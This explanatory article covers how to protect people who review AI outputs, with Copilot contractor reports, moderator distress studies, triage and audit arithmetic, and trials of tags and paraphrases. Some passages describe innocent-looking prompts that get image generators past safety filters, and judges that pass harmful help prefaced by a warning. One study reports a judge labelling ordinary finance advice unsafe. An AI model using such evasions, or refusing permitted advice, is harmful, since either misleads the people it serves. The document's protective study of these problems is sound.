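# Protecting human reviewers from harmful AI-generated content

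## Who reviews AI outputs and how the outputs can harm them

Human reviewers read, view, test or approve what AI systems produce. Developers rely on them to train and evaluate models, and companies that let AI systems act for them rely on them to stop bad actions before they happen. Some outputs can harm reviewers, such as images of sexual violence or files that infect the computer on which they are opened. Protecting reviewers means arranging the work so that they are exposed to less of this material, or exposed to it less directly and more gradually, while still seeing enough to judge it correctly.

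### The people who do the reviewing

Reviewers go by many job titles, including raters, who score or compare a model's answers. Citing leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, on the technology news site 404 Media, that people read ChatGPT users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, these raters judge whether a reply answers the question and whether it is patronising, sycophantic or too fond of emojis. One of them called the work "very rote". The work can also be intimate, because many people use ChatGPT as a friend or therapist. OpenAI admitted that its anonymising filter may let some personal details through.

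Data labellers describe or mark up the material from which a model learns. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, an AFP report published by Dawn (2025), gives the example of training a model to write autopsy reports, for which workers must first sort and annotate thousands of crime-scene photographs. These photographs are inputs to a model, but technology companies contract out such labelling along with the judging of outputs.

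Red-teamers test a model by trying to make it produce harmful outputs. Moderators decide whether content breaks a platform's rules. Most of them judge users' posts, but AI-generated images and text now arrive in the same queues. The newest kind of reviewer oversees an agent, an AI system whose outputs are actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing files. The agent proposes an action and waits for the reviewer to allow or refuse it. This reviewer is often an ordinary employee or customer who doesn't think of the task as reviewing.

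Reviewing AI outputs still requires people. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who interviewed such workers in 30 countries, told AFP that new generative models will need human-verified data "for as long as it's based on automated learning". As models improve, checking their outputs requires more specialised knowledge, such as chemistry or a less common language. Moderation also depends on context. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) notes that moderators have to catch coded meanings across cultures, often within 10 to 30 seconds and sometimes thousands of times in a shift. With agents, someone must also have the authority to permit an action and be accountable for it afterwards.

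### The Copilot reviewers

Microsoft's Copilot is the best current example of how reviewers can encounter disturbing material they never agreed to see. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026), published on 28 September 2026, reported that at least hundreds of contractors look at users' prompts and the photographs that users upload for editing. Cox based this on internal instructions, real prompts and pictures, threads from the contractors' message board, and an anonymous worker's testimony. He also reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors, some of whom read real ChatGPT prompts.

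Digital Trends' *Copilot photo uploads can reach human reviewers, and faces reportedly aren’t blurred* reports that contractors see the original picture and the user's instruction, then two edited versions side by side. The contractor checks whether each edit does what the user asked and leaves the rest of the picture alone, looks for visual defects, and picks the better one. In its guidance, Microsoft tells contractors to go with their first impression: "Your gut reaction as a human viewer matters."

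Many of the requests were sexual. Contractors described prompts to shorten a real woman's skirt, enlarge her breasts or put her in a sexual position. Others saw pro-anorexia content, and one wrote, "I recoiled." Another reported a prompt that seemed designed to produce a suggestive picture of a group of young girls. Faces were visible throughout. After receiving a set of upskirt photographs, one contractor asked for a way to flag unsafe content.

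Microsoft pays these people to rate the quality of an image edit, not to decide whether the image is acceptable. This makes their exposure worse in one respect, because they have to inspect the disturbing part of the image and then compare it with a second version, whereas a moderator can often reject an image at a glance. A reviewer's job title therefore doesn't reliably indicate what they will see.

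It is unknown how often contractors see such images, and nobody has measured the contractors' distress. Microsoft told 404 Media that it uses customer data as its terms of use describe, including to improve products and enforce its code of conduct, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot prompt reviewers report being flooded with explicit images*. An older Microsoft privacy FAQ mentions human review of some Copilot conversations. But as Mynavi News' *Copilotのプロンプトや画像、人間の委託作業員がレビュー* (2026) points out, that FAQ does not apply to the version of Copilot that Microsoft has offered since 18 August 2026, and it is unclear whether the FAQ ever referred to this contract work.

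### Four kinds of harm

An output can harm in four ways, and a protection against one of them may be useless against the others.

**Distress** is the most familiar harm. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told AFP of days spent zooming in on dead people's wounds to outline them. In US lawsuits against the labelling company Scale AI, workers said they had to converse with a chatbot about questions such as "How to poison a person?" Scale AI would not discuss the cases but said it always warns workers of such topics in advance and lets them stop a task at any time. The fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the standard American psychiatric reference, lists repeated or extreme exposure to the details of traumatic events as a possible cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), including exposure through pictures or electronic media if it is part of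 the person's work.

**Influence on beliefs and judgement** can harm reviewers without upsetting them. A rater might check an answer about a medicine, find it confident and well organised, and mark it correct although the dose is wrong. The rater then holds a false belief, and if the developer trains on that rating, the model learns the mistake. Guidance to trust one's gut probably makes this more likely, since a polished answer makes a good first impression. Experimenters have begun to measure how far AI-written arguments shift people's views. Reviewers' beliefs may also change more slowly. The secondary trauma questionnaire that Spence and DeMarco gave to moderators includes the statement that most people are not trustworthy, on the understanding that long exposure to the worst of human behaviour can alter how a person sees everyone else.

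**Damage to the reviewer's computer or data** can happen when a reviewer opens or runs an output. A reviewer testing a generated script may run it, and the script may delete files or send saved passwords to a stranger. Opening a spreadsheet or a link can do the same. Many reviewers work at home, where the computer at risk may belong to their household.

**Actions that take effect whatever the reviewer sees** are a risk with agents. An approver might agree to an agent's request to clear out old files, but the command deletes customer records. Or the agent might have already sent a message by the time a person opens the log. These actions harm someone else, even if they don't upset or influence the reviewer or damage the reviewer's laptop. Incidents of this kind have happened with real agents.

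### How common distress is

Distress is the only harm with prevalence figures of any quality, and most of these concern moderators of user content. The best come from *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors and then compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technical-support staff. It measured PTSD mainly with the PDS-5, a 24-item questionnaire about the past two weeks, on which a score of 27.5 or more indicates a probable diagnosis. Spence and DeMarco, at Middlesex University, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company that serves the entertainment industry, using the CORE-10, which asks ten questions about general psychological distress over the past week.

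| Study | Group | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 166 international moderators | PDS-5 questionnaire | 25.9% with probable PTSD |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 19 US moderators | PDS-5 questionnaire | 26.3% with probable PTSD |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 19 US moderators | Clinical interview | 5.3% (one person) with current PTSD |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 26 US data labellers and support staff | PDS-5 questionnaire | 15.4% with probable PTSD |
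| Gauthier and colleagues | 26 US data labellers and support staff | Clinical interview | None with current PTSD |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 moderators at one company | CORE-10 questionnaire | 24.4% with moderate to severe distress |

The figure of about 26% deserves some caution because it is the share of moderators who scored above a cut-off on a questionnaire. Trained interviewers found current PTSD in only one of the 19 US moderators. Part of the gap may arise because the questionnaire covers trauma from any part of life, so a high score need not come from work. The groups are also so small that the difference on the questionnaire between moderators (26.3%) and comparison workers (15.4%) is not statistically significant. Gauthier and colleagues report a large difference in severity as rated by the interviewers. But the interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma,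 which apparently meant that 25 of the 26 comparison workers scored zero automatically, so I would not rely much on the size of that difference.

The evidence on depression looks somewhat firmer. Interviewers found a current mood disorder in three of the 19 moderators and in none of the 26 people in the comparison group. Eleven of the moderators had a history of major depression, compared with seven of the comparison group. Three months later, though, the groups no longer differed on depression. Nobody had assessed the moderators before they started moderating, and Gauthier and colleagues say that their results do not show that the work causes illness. Microsoft paid for the research but, according to the paper, had no part in its design, analysis or publication.

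In the results section of the Middlesex survey, 24.4% of moderators had moderate to severe distress, although the abstract gives the share as "over a quarter" and Middlesex University's press release, *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025), as just over a quarter. A third of the sample scored 13 or more out of 40, a level associated with clinical depression. Four in five of the company's moderators took part, so self-selection is less of a concern than in an open online survey.

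It is plausible but unproven that reducing moderators' exposure to distressing content would reduce their distress. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw such content daily scored about 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10, a measure of psychological distress, than those who saw it less than monthly or never. Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between distress and hours of exposure per day. But their moderators mostly spent about four hours a day or less on such content, perhaps because employers cap it, and a range that narrow could easily hide a relationship.

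The figures also do not transfer directly to people who review model outputs. Neither study counted red-teamers or chatbot raters separately. Moderators mostly see material that a user or a filter has already flagged, while a rater may read ordinary requests for hours before something awful appears. The comparison group of labellers and support staff may resemble many raters more closely than the moderators do, but its members did not expect distressing content when they took their jobs, and only one of the 26 reported work material that could count as traumatic. The Copilot contractors do not fit that description. It is also unclear whether a generated picture of an atrocity affects people as a real one does, though this matters less for the Copilot contractors, who were looking at photographs of actual women.

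Moderators and reviewers of AI outputs do, however, work in similar conditions. *I've Seen Enough* warns that the same mixture of repetitive exposure, organisational pressure and poor support "could emerge in red-teaming". *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes contract moderators without adequate health insurance, one of whom had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey by a union and the organisation TechEquity, in which 23% of 160 US data workers had health insurance from their employer. Red-teamers also face the strain of playing a malicious user. It seems reasonable to conclude that the moderator figures show what can happen to reviewers whose queues are full of disturbing material, but that it would be a mistake to apply the 26% figure to everyone who rates chatbot answers.

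### Distancing, staged presentation and sandboxes

Distancing means putting something between the reviewer and the raw output. It may be an altered image (a blurred photograph, for example), a paraphrase, a summary, a separate machine, or a mental technique, such as viewing a picture as evidence to classify rather than an event to imagine.

Staged presentation shows an output in steps, from least to most revealing, and stops as soon as the reviewer can decide. The reviewer might first see a label reading "graphic violence", then a one-sentence description, then a blurred thumbnail, and open the full picture only if still unsure. Each step takes time, which many reviewers lack. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated time felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. If an employer adds steps without allowing more time, reviewers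 may click straight through to the full picture.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where a reviewer can open or run an output without it affecting other systems. If the file is malicious, it damages a machine that holds nothing of value and that the reviewer can wipe afterwards. A sandbox does not protect the reviewer from distressing content, such as a horrifying video.

### What the experiments measure

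In most experiments on these methods, people review material with and without a protection, and researchers then compare their mood, memories and decisions.

Researchers usually measure mood with the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), which lists ten words for pleasant feelings and ten for unpleasant ones. The participant rates each word from 1 to 5, and the ratings in each group add up to a score between 10 and 50. Separate scores are useful because a session of grim images can reduce a person's enthusiasm without making them more upset, or the reverse. Researchers also measure state anxiety, which is how anxious someone feels at that moment, whereas trait anxiety is how anxious they usually are. They measure state anxiety before and after a session to see how it changed. Both measures detect a reaction within minutes, but neither predicts whether someone will be ill in six months.

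Intrusion counts come closer to that. An intrusion is an unwanted, involuntary memory of the material, and is a common symptom of PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues asked moderators how many work-related intrusions they had experienced in the past two weeks, and how distressing the worst one was on a scale from 1 to 7. The international moderators reported an average of 13 intrusions, with a standard deviation of 15. Because people vary so widely, it will be hard to detect even a useful reduction in a small experiment.

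The number of intrusions alone can also be misleading. In the US sample, moderators and comparison workers began with similar numbers of intrusions, but moderators rated the distress from their worst one at 3.0, while comparison workers rated theirs at 1.5. Among the international moderators with a history of trauma, higher distress ratings were associated with more severe PTSD symptoms, but the number of intrusions was not.

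Decision accuracy is the share of items on which the reviewer's verdict matches a reference answer, such as the agreed label of several experts. It helps show whether a protection has made reviews less reliable, but a single percentage can hide the most important failure, which is missing harmful outputs. For example, if 50 of 1,000 outputs break the rules, a reviewer who sees only heavily blurred versions and passes them all scores 95% but misses all 50 violations. A useful experiment therefore reports missed harmful items separately from wrongly rejected harmless ones.

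## Deciding which outputs a person needs to see

Most outputs do not need a human reader, and an output that never reaches reviewers cannot distress them. Triage is automatic sorting that decides which outputs a person sees at all. It usually has four steps:

1. A classifier or a model judge scores each output for how likely it is to be harmful. A classifier is a model trained to sort items into categories. A model judge is a general language model that the developer instructs to assess outputs against a written policy.
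2. The system blocks outputs that score above an upper threshold and passes those that score below a lower one.
3. People read the outputs that fall between the two thresholds, known as the uncertain band.
4. People also read a random sample of the outputs that the system decided alone. This is the audit.

In an invented example, a system screens 50,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. It blocks 80% of the harmful outputs, passes 5% and sends 15% to people. It passes 95% of the harmless outputs and sends the other 5% to people.

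| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked automatically | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Sent to people | 150 | 2,450 | 2,600 |
| Passed automatically | 50 | 46,550 | 46,600 |
| All outputs | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |

Triage reduces the number of outputs reviewers have to read from 50,000 to 2,600, and the number of harmful ones they see by 85%, from 1,000 to 150. However, 50 harmful outputs get through without a reviewer seeing them.

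The system needs to score the output itself, because a harmless prompt can produce a harmful result. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. When both the text classifiers and the human raters considered a prompt safe, raters still judged 64% of the resulting images unsafe. Image classifiers did better but still passed about 14% of the images that raters called unsafe. Contestants were looking for failures, so these rates would be far too high as estimates for ordinary traffic.

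### How wide to make the uncertain band

A wider band catches more harmful outputs but gives people more to read. Suppose the developer in the example reduces the lower threshold, so that reviewers also see 25 of the 50 harmful outputs that were previously missed and 2,450 more harmless ones. They would read an average of 99 extra outputs to find each additional harmful one. The extra reading is worth it if a missed output could give someone instructions for making a poison, but probably not if it would only be a mild insult.

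A narrower band makes sense where wrongly blocking an output does little harm. A developer filtering training data could discard all 2,600 uncertain outputs, which would lose 5% of all harmless outputs but spare reviewers the 150 harmful ones in the uncertain group. The same policy would be bad for a chatbot that answers questions about sexual abuse, because it would turn away people who need help. It would also distort any measurement of how often a model produces harmful outputs, because the uncertain ones would not be counted.

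In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) train a second model to estimate the probability that the first model's verdict is correct. A person reviews the output if that probability falls below a threshold, which the team sets by comparing the cost of a review (the reviewer's time multiplied by their hourly wage) with the cost of a missed error (the revenue lost when customers leave). On their figures, a review cost about 0.64 times as much as a missed error. Most of the team works for Zefr, a company with a commercial interest in moderation. Their calculation leaves out distress to reviewers, which would favour sending fewer outputs to review, and harm to people who aren't customers, which would favour sending more.

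In their system, the model can also flag a case as lacking evidence, perhaps because a video frame is unclear, or as not covered by the policy. Bachar and colleagues send the first kind to senior reviewers and use the second to revise the policy. Those revisions could spare reviewers a lot of reading, because one clearer rule may settle hundreds of similar outputs.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to which cases people would dispute. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap commercial classifier on 142,658 online comments, each labelled with the share of human raters who called it toxic. The sample deliberately included many disputed comments. The classifier's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments that divided raters most, and it was often nearly certain about sarcasm and coded language. Where it gave a 97% probability of toxicity, on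 average only 49% of raters agreed. A system that sent reviewers only the cases where the classifier was unsure would therefore decide many disputed comments automatically.

Yadav identified disputed comments better by asking the classifier about six specific features, such as threats and insults, and looking for comments where several answers were borderline. This method ranked a highly disputed comment above a less disputed one 75% of the time, compared with 46% for the classifier's confidence alone. But confidence still worked better for avoiding serious mistakes, and classifiers built specially for toxicity gained nothing from the extra questions. So developers need to decide whether reviewers should mainly settle disputed cases or catch serious mistakes.

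Doubtful outputs can also go to a stronger model before they go to a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tests this approach for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. On one difficult set, the method could guarantee over 80% agreement with people by leaving about a fifth of the comparisons undecided. The paper did not test harmful content, where the guarantee would need new human labels.

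### Auditing what people never see

The operators of a real system wouldn't know that it had passed 50 harmful outputs. To estimate the number, reviewers can read a random sample of the 46,600 outputs that the system passed. The sample has to be random because the system's worst mistakes are harmful outputs with very low scores, which reviewers would never find by checking only borderline outputs.

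Suppose reviewers read 3,000 passed outputs and find three harmful ones. The estimated rate is 0.1%, which implies about 47 misses among the 46,600. With so few finds, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, or roughly 10 to 136 misses.

If reviewers find no harmful outputs in a random sample, the true rate may still be above zero. When a proportion *p* of outputs is harmful, the chance that *n* random outputs include no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Reviewers who find no harmful outputs among *n* can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. After a clean audit of 300 outputs, this limit is about 1%, which in the example allows for up to 466 misses. If the pile contained 50 misses, an audit of that size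 would find none of them about 72% of the time.

The rule holds only if reviewers recognise every harmful output they read. If they notice only 80% of them, the limit for a clean audit of 300 outputs rises from 1% to 1.25%. Developers can test reviewers by mixing items with known answers into their work. Quaye and colleagues did this with 10% of each rater's items, and raters gave the expected answer on 92% of images and 82% of prompts.

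Auditing passed outputs takes time but causes little distress, since only about three in 3,000 are harmful. Auditing blocked outputs is much more unpleasant because nearly all of them are harmful. The developer still needs to check whether the system blocked harmless outputs by mistake, but can use a small sample and show reviewers a summary first.

An overall audit can hide poor performance in one language. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) calculated how many cases a fair comparison between languages needs. If the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting that one language has a rate of 20%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800 cases per language. With only 100 cases in each of ten languages, the highest and lowest measured error rates would differ by about nine percentage points on average,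 even if the system served all ten equally well.

### How well model judges agree with people

Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If a judge and a person each call 95% of outputs safe, they would agree on 90.5% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In this example, raw agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47.

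The table below compares results from five papers that checked model judges against people: *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), *IndicSafeEval* (2026), *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), *IndicSafe* (2026) and *MHSafeEval* (2026).

| Study | What the judge assessed | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | 185 responses in English, Chinese or a mixture | 0.86 |
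| *IndicSafeEval* | Responses in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi | 0.81 to 0.84 |
| *Omni-SafetyBench* | 500 responses from audio-visual models | 0.78 |
| *IndicSafe* | 3,000 responses, mostly in South Asian languages | About 0.64 |
| *MHSafeEval* | 100 counselling dialogues | 0.33 to 0.39 |

Judges perform best when they only have to decide whether a response is safe. The lower figure in *IndicSafe* may partly reflect its four labels, one of which was "ambiguous". People also disagree with one another. The three annotators in *Omni-SafetyBench* had an agreement score of 0.84, only slightly above the judges' 0.78. Several of these samples contained a much larger share of harmful responses than ordinary traffic would, so their error rates don't apply directly to a live queue.

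Emotional tone appears to be harder. In *MHSafeEval*, the judge caught 92% to 95% of the counselling replies that experts called harmful, so most of the disagreement was probably over replies that the experts found acceptable. In triage, such a judge would send reviewers acceptable replies they didn't need to read, but it would miss few harmful ones. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe Microsoft's tests of how chatbots respond to users who are bereaved or talk of self-harm. They argue that only people can assess the full range of ways users might take such replies.

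Microsoft's red team reported that model judges work well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content, but less well in medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It used subject experts for outputs that neither the red-teamers nor the models could assess. These are practitioners' impressions, without figures for how often the models agreed with human reviewers, and model judges have improved since. Still, they suggest that specialised outputs should go to the few people who can understand them.

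Agreement between the judge and human annotators also varies by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by AI safety institutes and other government bodies. The judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, one user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because it seemed to endorse and enable the test. Most languages had few annotators, so some of the variation may come from differences between individual annotators.

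Judges can also fail on hateful statements that contain no slurs or swear words. Sabadin and colleagues tested three guard models, which developers use to filter what goes into and comes out of chatbots. PolyGuard, the best at catching such statements, missed 0.7% of them in English, 16% in Arabic and 40% in Hindi written in Latin letters. It missed so few in English partly because it flagged text very freely, including 61% of harmless English sentences that resembled hate speech. A larger model didn't necessarily help, as the bigger of two versions of another guard model missed more in both Arabic and Hindi. The differences between languages are large, although the researchers used the guard models outside their intended task and work with a company that builds such systems.

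Using several judges does not reliably solve the problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on the same answers. The judges agreed moderately well on whether answers to violent or criminal requests were safe. They gave answers on matters such as finance or hiring the same label about three-quarters of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was near zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of this advice unsafe on the grounds that models should not give it, so a more exact policy might remove some of the disagreement. The judges also disagreed on whether answers were culturally sensitive. The study used small or older models, and it had no human labels to show which judge was right.

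Developers should therefore set thresholds separately for each language and subject, and widen the band where audits show that the judge is weak. But if judges are worse in Arabic, for example, Arabic-speaking reviewers will have to see more of the harmful material.

### What remains for the reviewers

In the example, triage cuts the number of harmful outputs that reviewers see by 85% but raises their share of the queue from 2% to 5.8%. Whether this makes an individual reviewer's job worse depends on staffing. Suppose ten reviewers shared the original 50,000 outputs and each saw 100 harmful ones. If all ten stay, each now sees 15. If the employer keeps only one, that person reads fewer outputs than before but sees 150 harmful ones, an increase of 50%.

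The outputs that reach reviewers are also harder to judge. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of the field, describes a division of labour in which models decide easy cases and people handle those that depend on values, cultural context or unclear intent. Reviewers then lose the easy decisions that used to give them a rest. An employer that keeps the old hourly quota would be asking them to make harder decisions at the same speed.

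One response is to mix in harmless items. Adding 2,400 to the queue of 2,600 would reduce the harmful share to 3%, but reviewers would still see all 150 harmful outputs and have to work longer. It would be better to add the 3,000 audited outputs, which someone has to read anyway and which would bring the share down to about 2.7%. It is unclear whether lowering the share reduces distress. Each harmful output might be more shocking, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Limiting the number of harmful outputs each person sees per day protects reviewers more directly, and the employer can do this by having more reviewers.

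### Automating red-teaming and labelling

Red-teamers have to write harmful requests as well as read the answers, and automation can reduce both. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT can generate variations of a starting prompt, send them to the model under test and score the responses. A red-teamer can then look at how often each type of attack succeeded and read only a few examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT moved their team from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation, but they still use people to set priorities, define new kinds of harm and judge unfamiliar outputs. They also warn that these people may see disproportionate amounts of disturbing content and need to be able to step away.

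Automation makes each test less unpleasant, but it also makes testing easier, so developers may run far more tests. If the developer in the example generated ten times as many outputs with the same thresholds, reviewers would read 26,000 outputs, 1,500 of them harmful. That is more harmful material than they would have seen by reading all of the original 50,000. Once a type of failure is well established, red-teamers can count further cases automatically and read only a fixed number of them.

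Labellers can likewise apply one human decision to many similar items. Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Large-Scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models*, had a person label 1,000 disturbing images and 1,000 harmless ones. They then automatically gave the same labels to images that their model represented in a similar way. This covered 92.54% of the dataset, so people had to label only about one-thirteenth as many images. The method suits training data, where a few wrong labels do limited damage, but it would be riskier for decisions about individual users.

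### Material that reviewers may not lawfully hold

Some material, most clearly child sexual abuse imagery, is illegal for most reviewers to create or keep, even for testing. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess such images, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real ones. British law also covers "pseudo-photographs", which look like photographs but may be computer-made. In November 2025 the British government announced plans to let authorised organisations test whether AI models can produce such material, which ordinary testers had little legal room to do.

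Red-teamers should therefore not try to generate these images to see whether a model will comply. They can disconnect the image generator and test whether the system refuses the request before sending anything to the generator. They can separately test whether a model produces sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, since a model that can do both may be able to combine them. For known abuse images, companies compare files with lists of digital fingerprints supplied by child-protection organisations, so nobody has to look at the picture again. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on the list, so a classifier may have to identify it.

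Triage has to send suspected child sexual abuse material to a small trained team with legal advice, not to the ordinary queue. Reviewers may still come across it, especially in a random audit, so they need to know in advance to stop, make no copies or screenshots, and alert the designated person. Deleting the file immediately may be wrong, because US online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve what they report. The Copilot contractor who saw a request for a suggestive picture of young girls needed a procedure like this, and so does anyone who rates images that strangers upload.

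## Replacing harmful text with a summary, paraphrase or label

Triage leaves reviewers with fewer outputs to read, but a larger share of them are harmful. An employer can protect reviewers further by having a model mark up, reword or shorten the text, or replace it with a label. The more the model changes the text, the more it removes that might upset the reviewer, but it may also remove details the reviewer needs to make a decision.

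The options, from most to least faithful, are:

1. The original with tags. A model labels the important phrases, for example as a threat or as the name of the group under attack. The reviewer can decide everything they could before, but still has to read all of the harmful text.
2. Substitution of the person or group under attack. A model swaps the target for a placeholder or a fictional character. The reviewer can still tell how violent or demeaning the text is, but not whether the policy protects that group or whether a claim about it is true.
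3. A softened paraphrase. A model replaces insults and graphic wording with milder phrases. The reviewer can follow the argument and usually infer the intent, but can't reliably judge tone or severity, or spot a slur.
4. A summary. The reviewer learns the subject and the general kind of harm, but loses the exact wording, the quantities and anything the summarising model treated as minor.
5. A category label, such as "hate speech: religion". This is enough to send the output to the right specialist, or to apply a rule that bans a whole category. It doesn't show whether the output expresses hatred, quotes it or argues against it.

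Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a note to the family next door, who belong to a religious minority. The chatbot's note contains a slur, tells the family to move away, and ends with a menacing remark about when their daughter walks home from school. The developer's policy requires reviewers to block text that demeans a religious group and to alert an urgent-response team to any threat against an identifiable person.

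| Form | What the reviewer reads | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original with tags | The whole note, with the slur tagged as an insult and the last line as a threat | Block and alert the team |
| Substitution | The same note, addressed to a family of hobbits | Block and alert the team, if the reviewer knows that the hobbits stand for real neighbours |
| Paraphrase | A note saying that the family is unwelcome and that the sender knows their daughter's routine | Block and alert the team |
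| Summary | "A hostile message telling neighbours from a religious minority to move away" | Block only |
| Label | "Hate speech: religion" | Block only |

The reviewer makes a different decision when given the summary, because it leaves out the daughter. They apply the policy correctly to what they read, but nobody looks into the threat. The paraphrase would also mislead the reviewer if the policy punished slurs more severely than other insults. Employers therefore need to work out which details their policy depends on before choosing between a summary, a paraphrase and a label.

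### Tags on the original

Tags leave the harmful text in place, so they reduce exposure only if reviewers finish with it sooner. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 800 posts without any aid, 800 with a general description of the rule the post had supposedly broken, and 800 with tags on the relevant phrases. Moderators took about 18 seconds per post on average, and the tags saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%. The general description saved no time, and only 8% of the moderators said they consistently considered it, compared with 60% for the tags. Neither aid significantly changed accuracy.

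The tags came from human annotations because the best available model was too unreliable. Deliberately including some wrong tags did not significantly reduce accuracy either. But these moderators were experienced, and Calabrese and colleagues cite earlier work in which wrong explanations changed the minds of less experienced annotators. The time saved protects moderators only if their employer doesn't fill it with more posts.

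Less experienced reviewers were more accurate but slower when comments had tags. *Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of displaying comments to 100 crowdworkers, who each judged about 63. The displays were plain text, tags showing the writer's intent (such as a threat or an insult), tags showing mentions of social groups, an AI classifier's confidence, and a randomised version of each of the three aids.

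| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 67% | 27.0 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 39.5 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 31.8 |
| Random confidence | 67% | 33.7 |

Intent tags raised accuracy by 12 percentage points over plain text, while group tags made almost no difference. But participants spent 23% longer on each comment with intent tags. The study did not measure distress, so it can't show whether the extra time made the work more upsetting. Participants rated the real and random confidence scores almost equally, which suggests they couldn't tell when the scores were meaningless.

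The gain from intent tags may be smaller in real moderation work. The researchers used only comments on which at least four of five senior moderators agreed, and real queues contain many disputed cases. An intent tag is also a hint that the comment is hateful, so some participants may have judged the tag more than the text.

### HateBuffer

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) tested whether rewording hateful comments protects the people who read them. The 80 participants, 11 of whom had moderated an online community, acted as moderators for a fictional Korean news site. Each participant read 100 real comments, half of them hateful. They rated how hateful each comment was and chose whether to keep or delete it. They completed questionnaires on mood and fatigue before and after the task.

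The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 20:

- The control group read the original comments, with the targets highlighted and the offensive phrases underlined.
- The anonymising group saw a grey cover over each target.
- The paraphrasing group saw milder wording in place of the offensive phrases. The language model GPT-4o wrote ten versions of each comment, and the researchers chose the best three.
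- The revealing group used the full HateBuffer system, with covers and paraphrases that they could click to see the original words.

The researchers also marked up and reworded the harmless comments, so that participants couldn't identify the hateful ones from the formatting alone.

| Average result | Control | Anonymising | Paraphrasing | Revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity rating of hateful comments (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
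| Fall in mood (scale from −24 to +24) | 10.1 | 8.0 | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| Rise in fatigue (scale from −28 to 54) | 6.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Recall (share of hateful comments deleted) | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Minutes for 100 comments | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

All three altered versions made the comments seem significantly less hateful, but none significantly improved mood or fatigue. Every group finished in a worse mood and more tired than it began. Mood fell slightly more in the paraphrasing and revealing groups than in the control group.

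The slight rise in recall is weak evidence of better moderation. The revealing group missed 14 or 15 of the 50 hateful comments and the control group missed 19, but the differences between groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.17). The averages also imply that the revealing group wrongly deleted six or seven of the 50 harmless comments, while the control group deleted about two. Participants may simply have become more willing to delete comments. One woman in the paraphrasing group said that she often deleted a comment after imagining the worst thing it could have contained.

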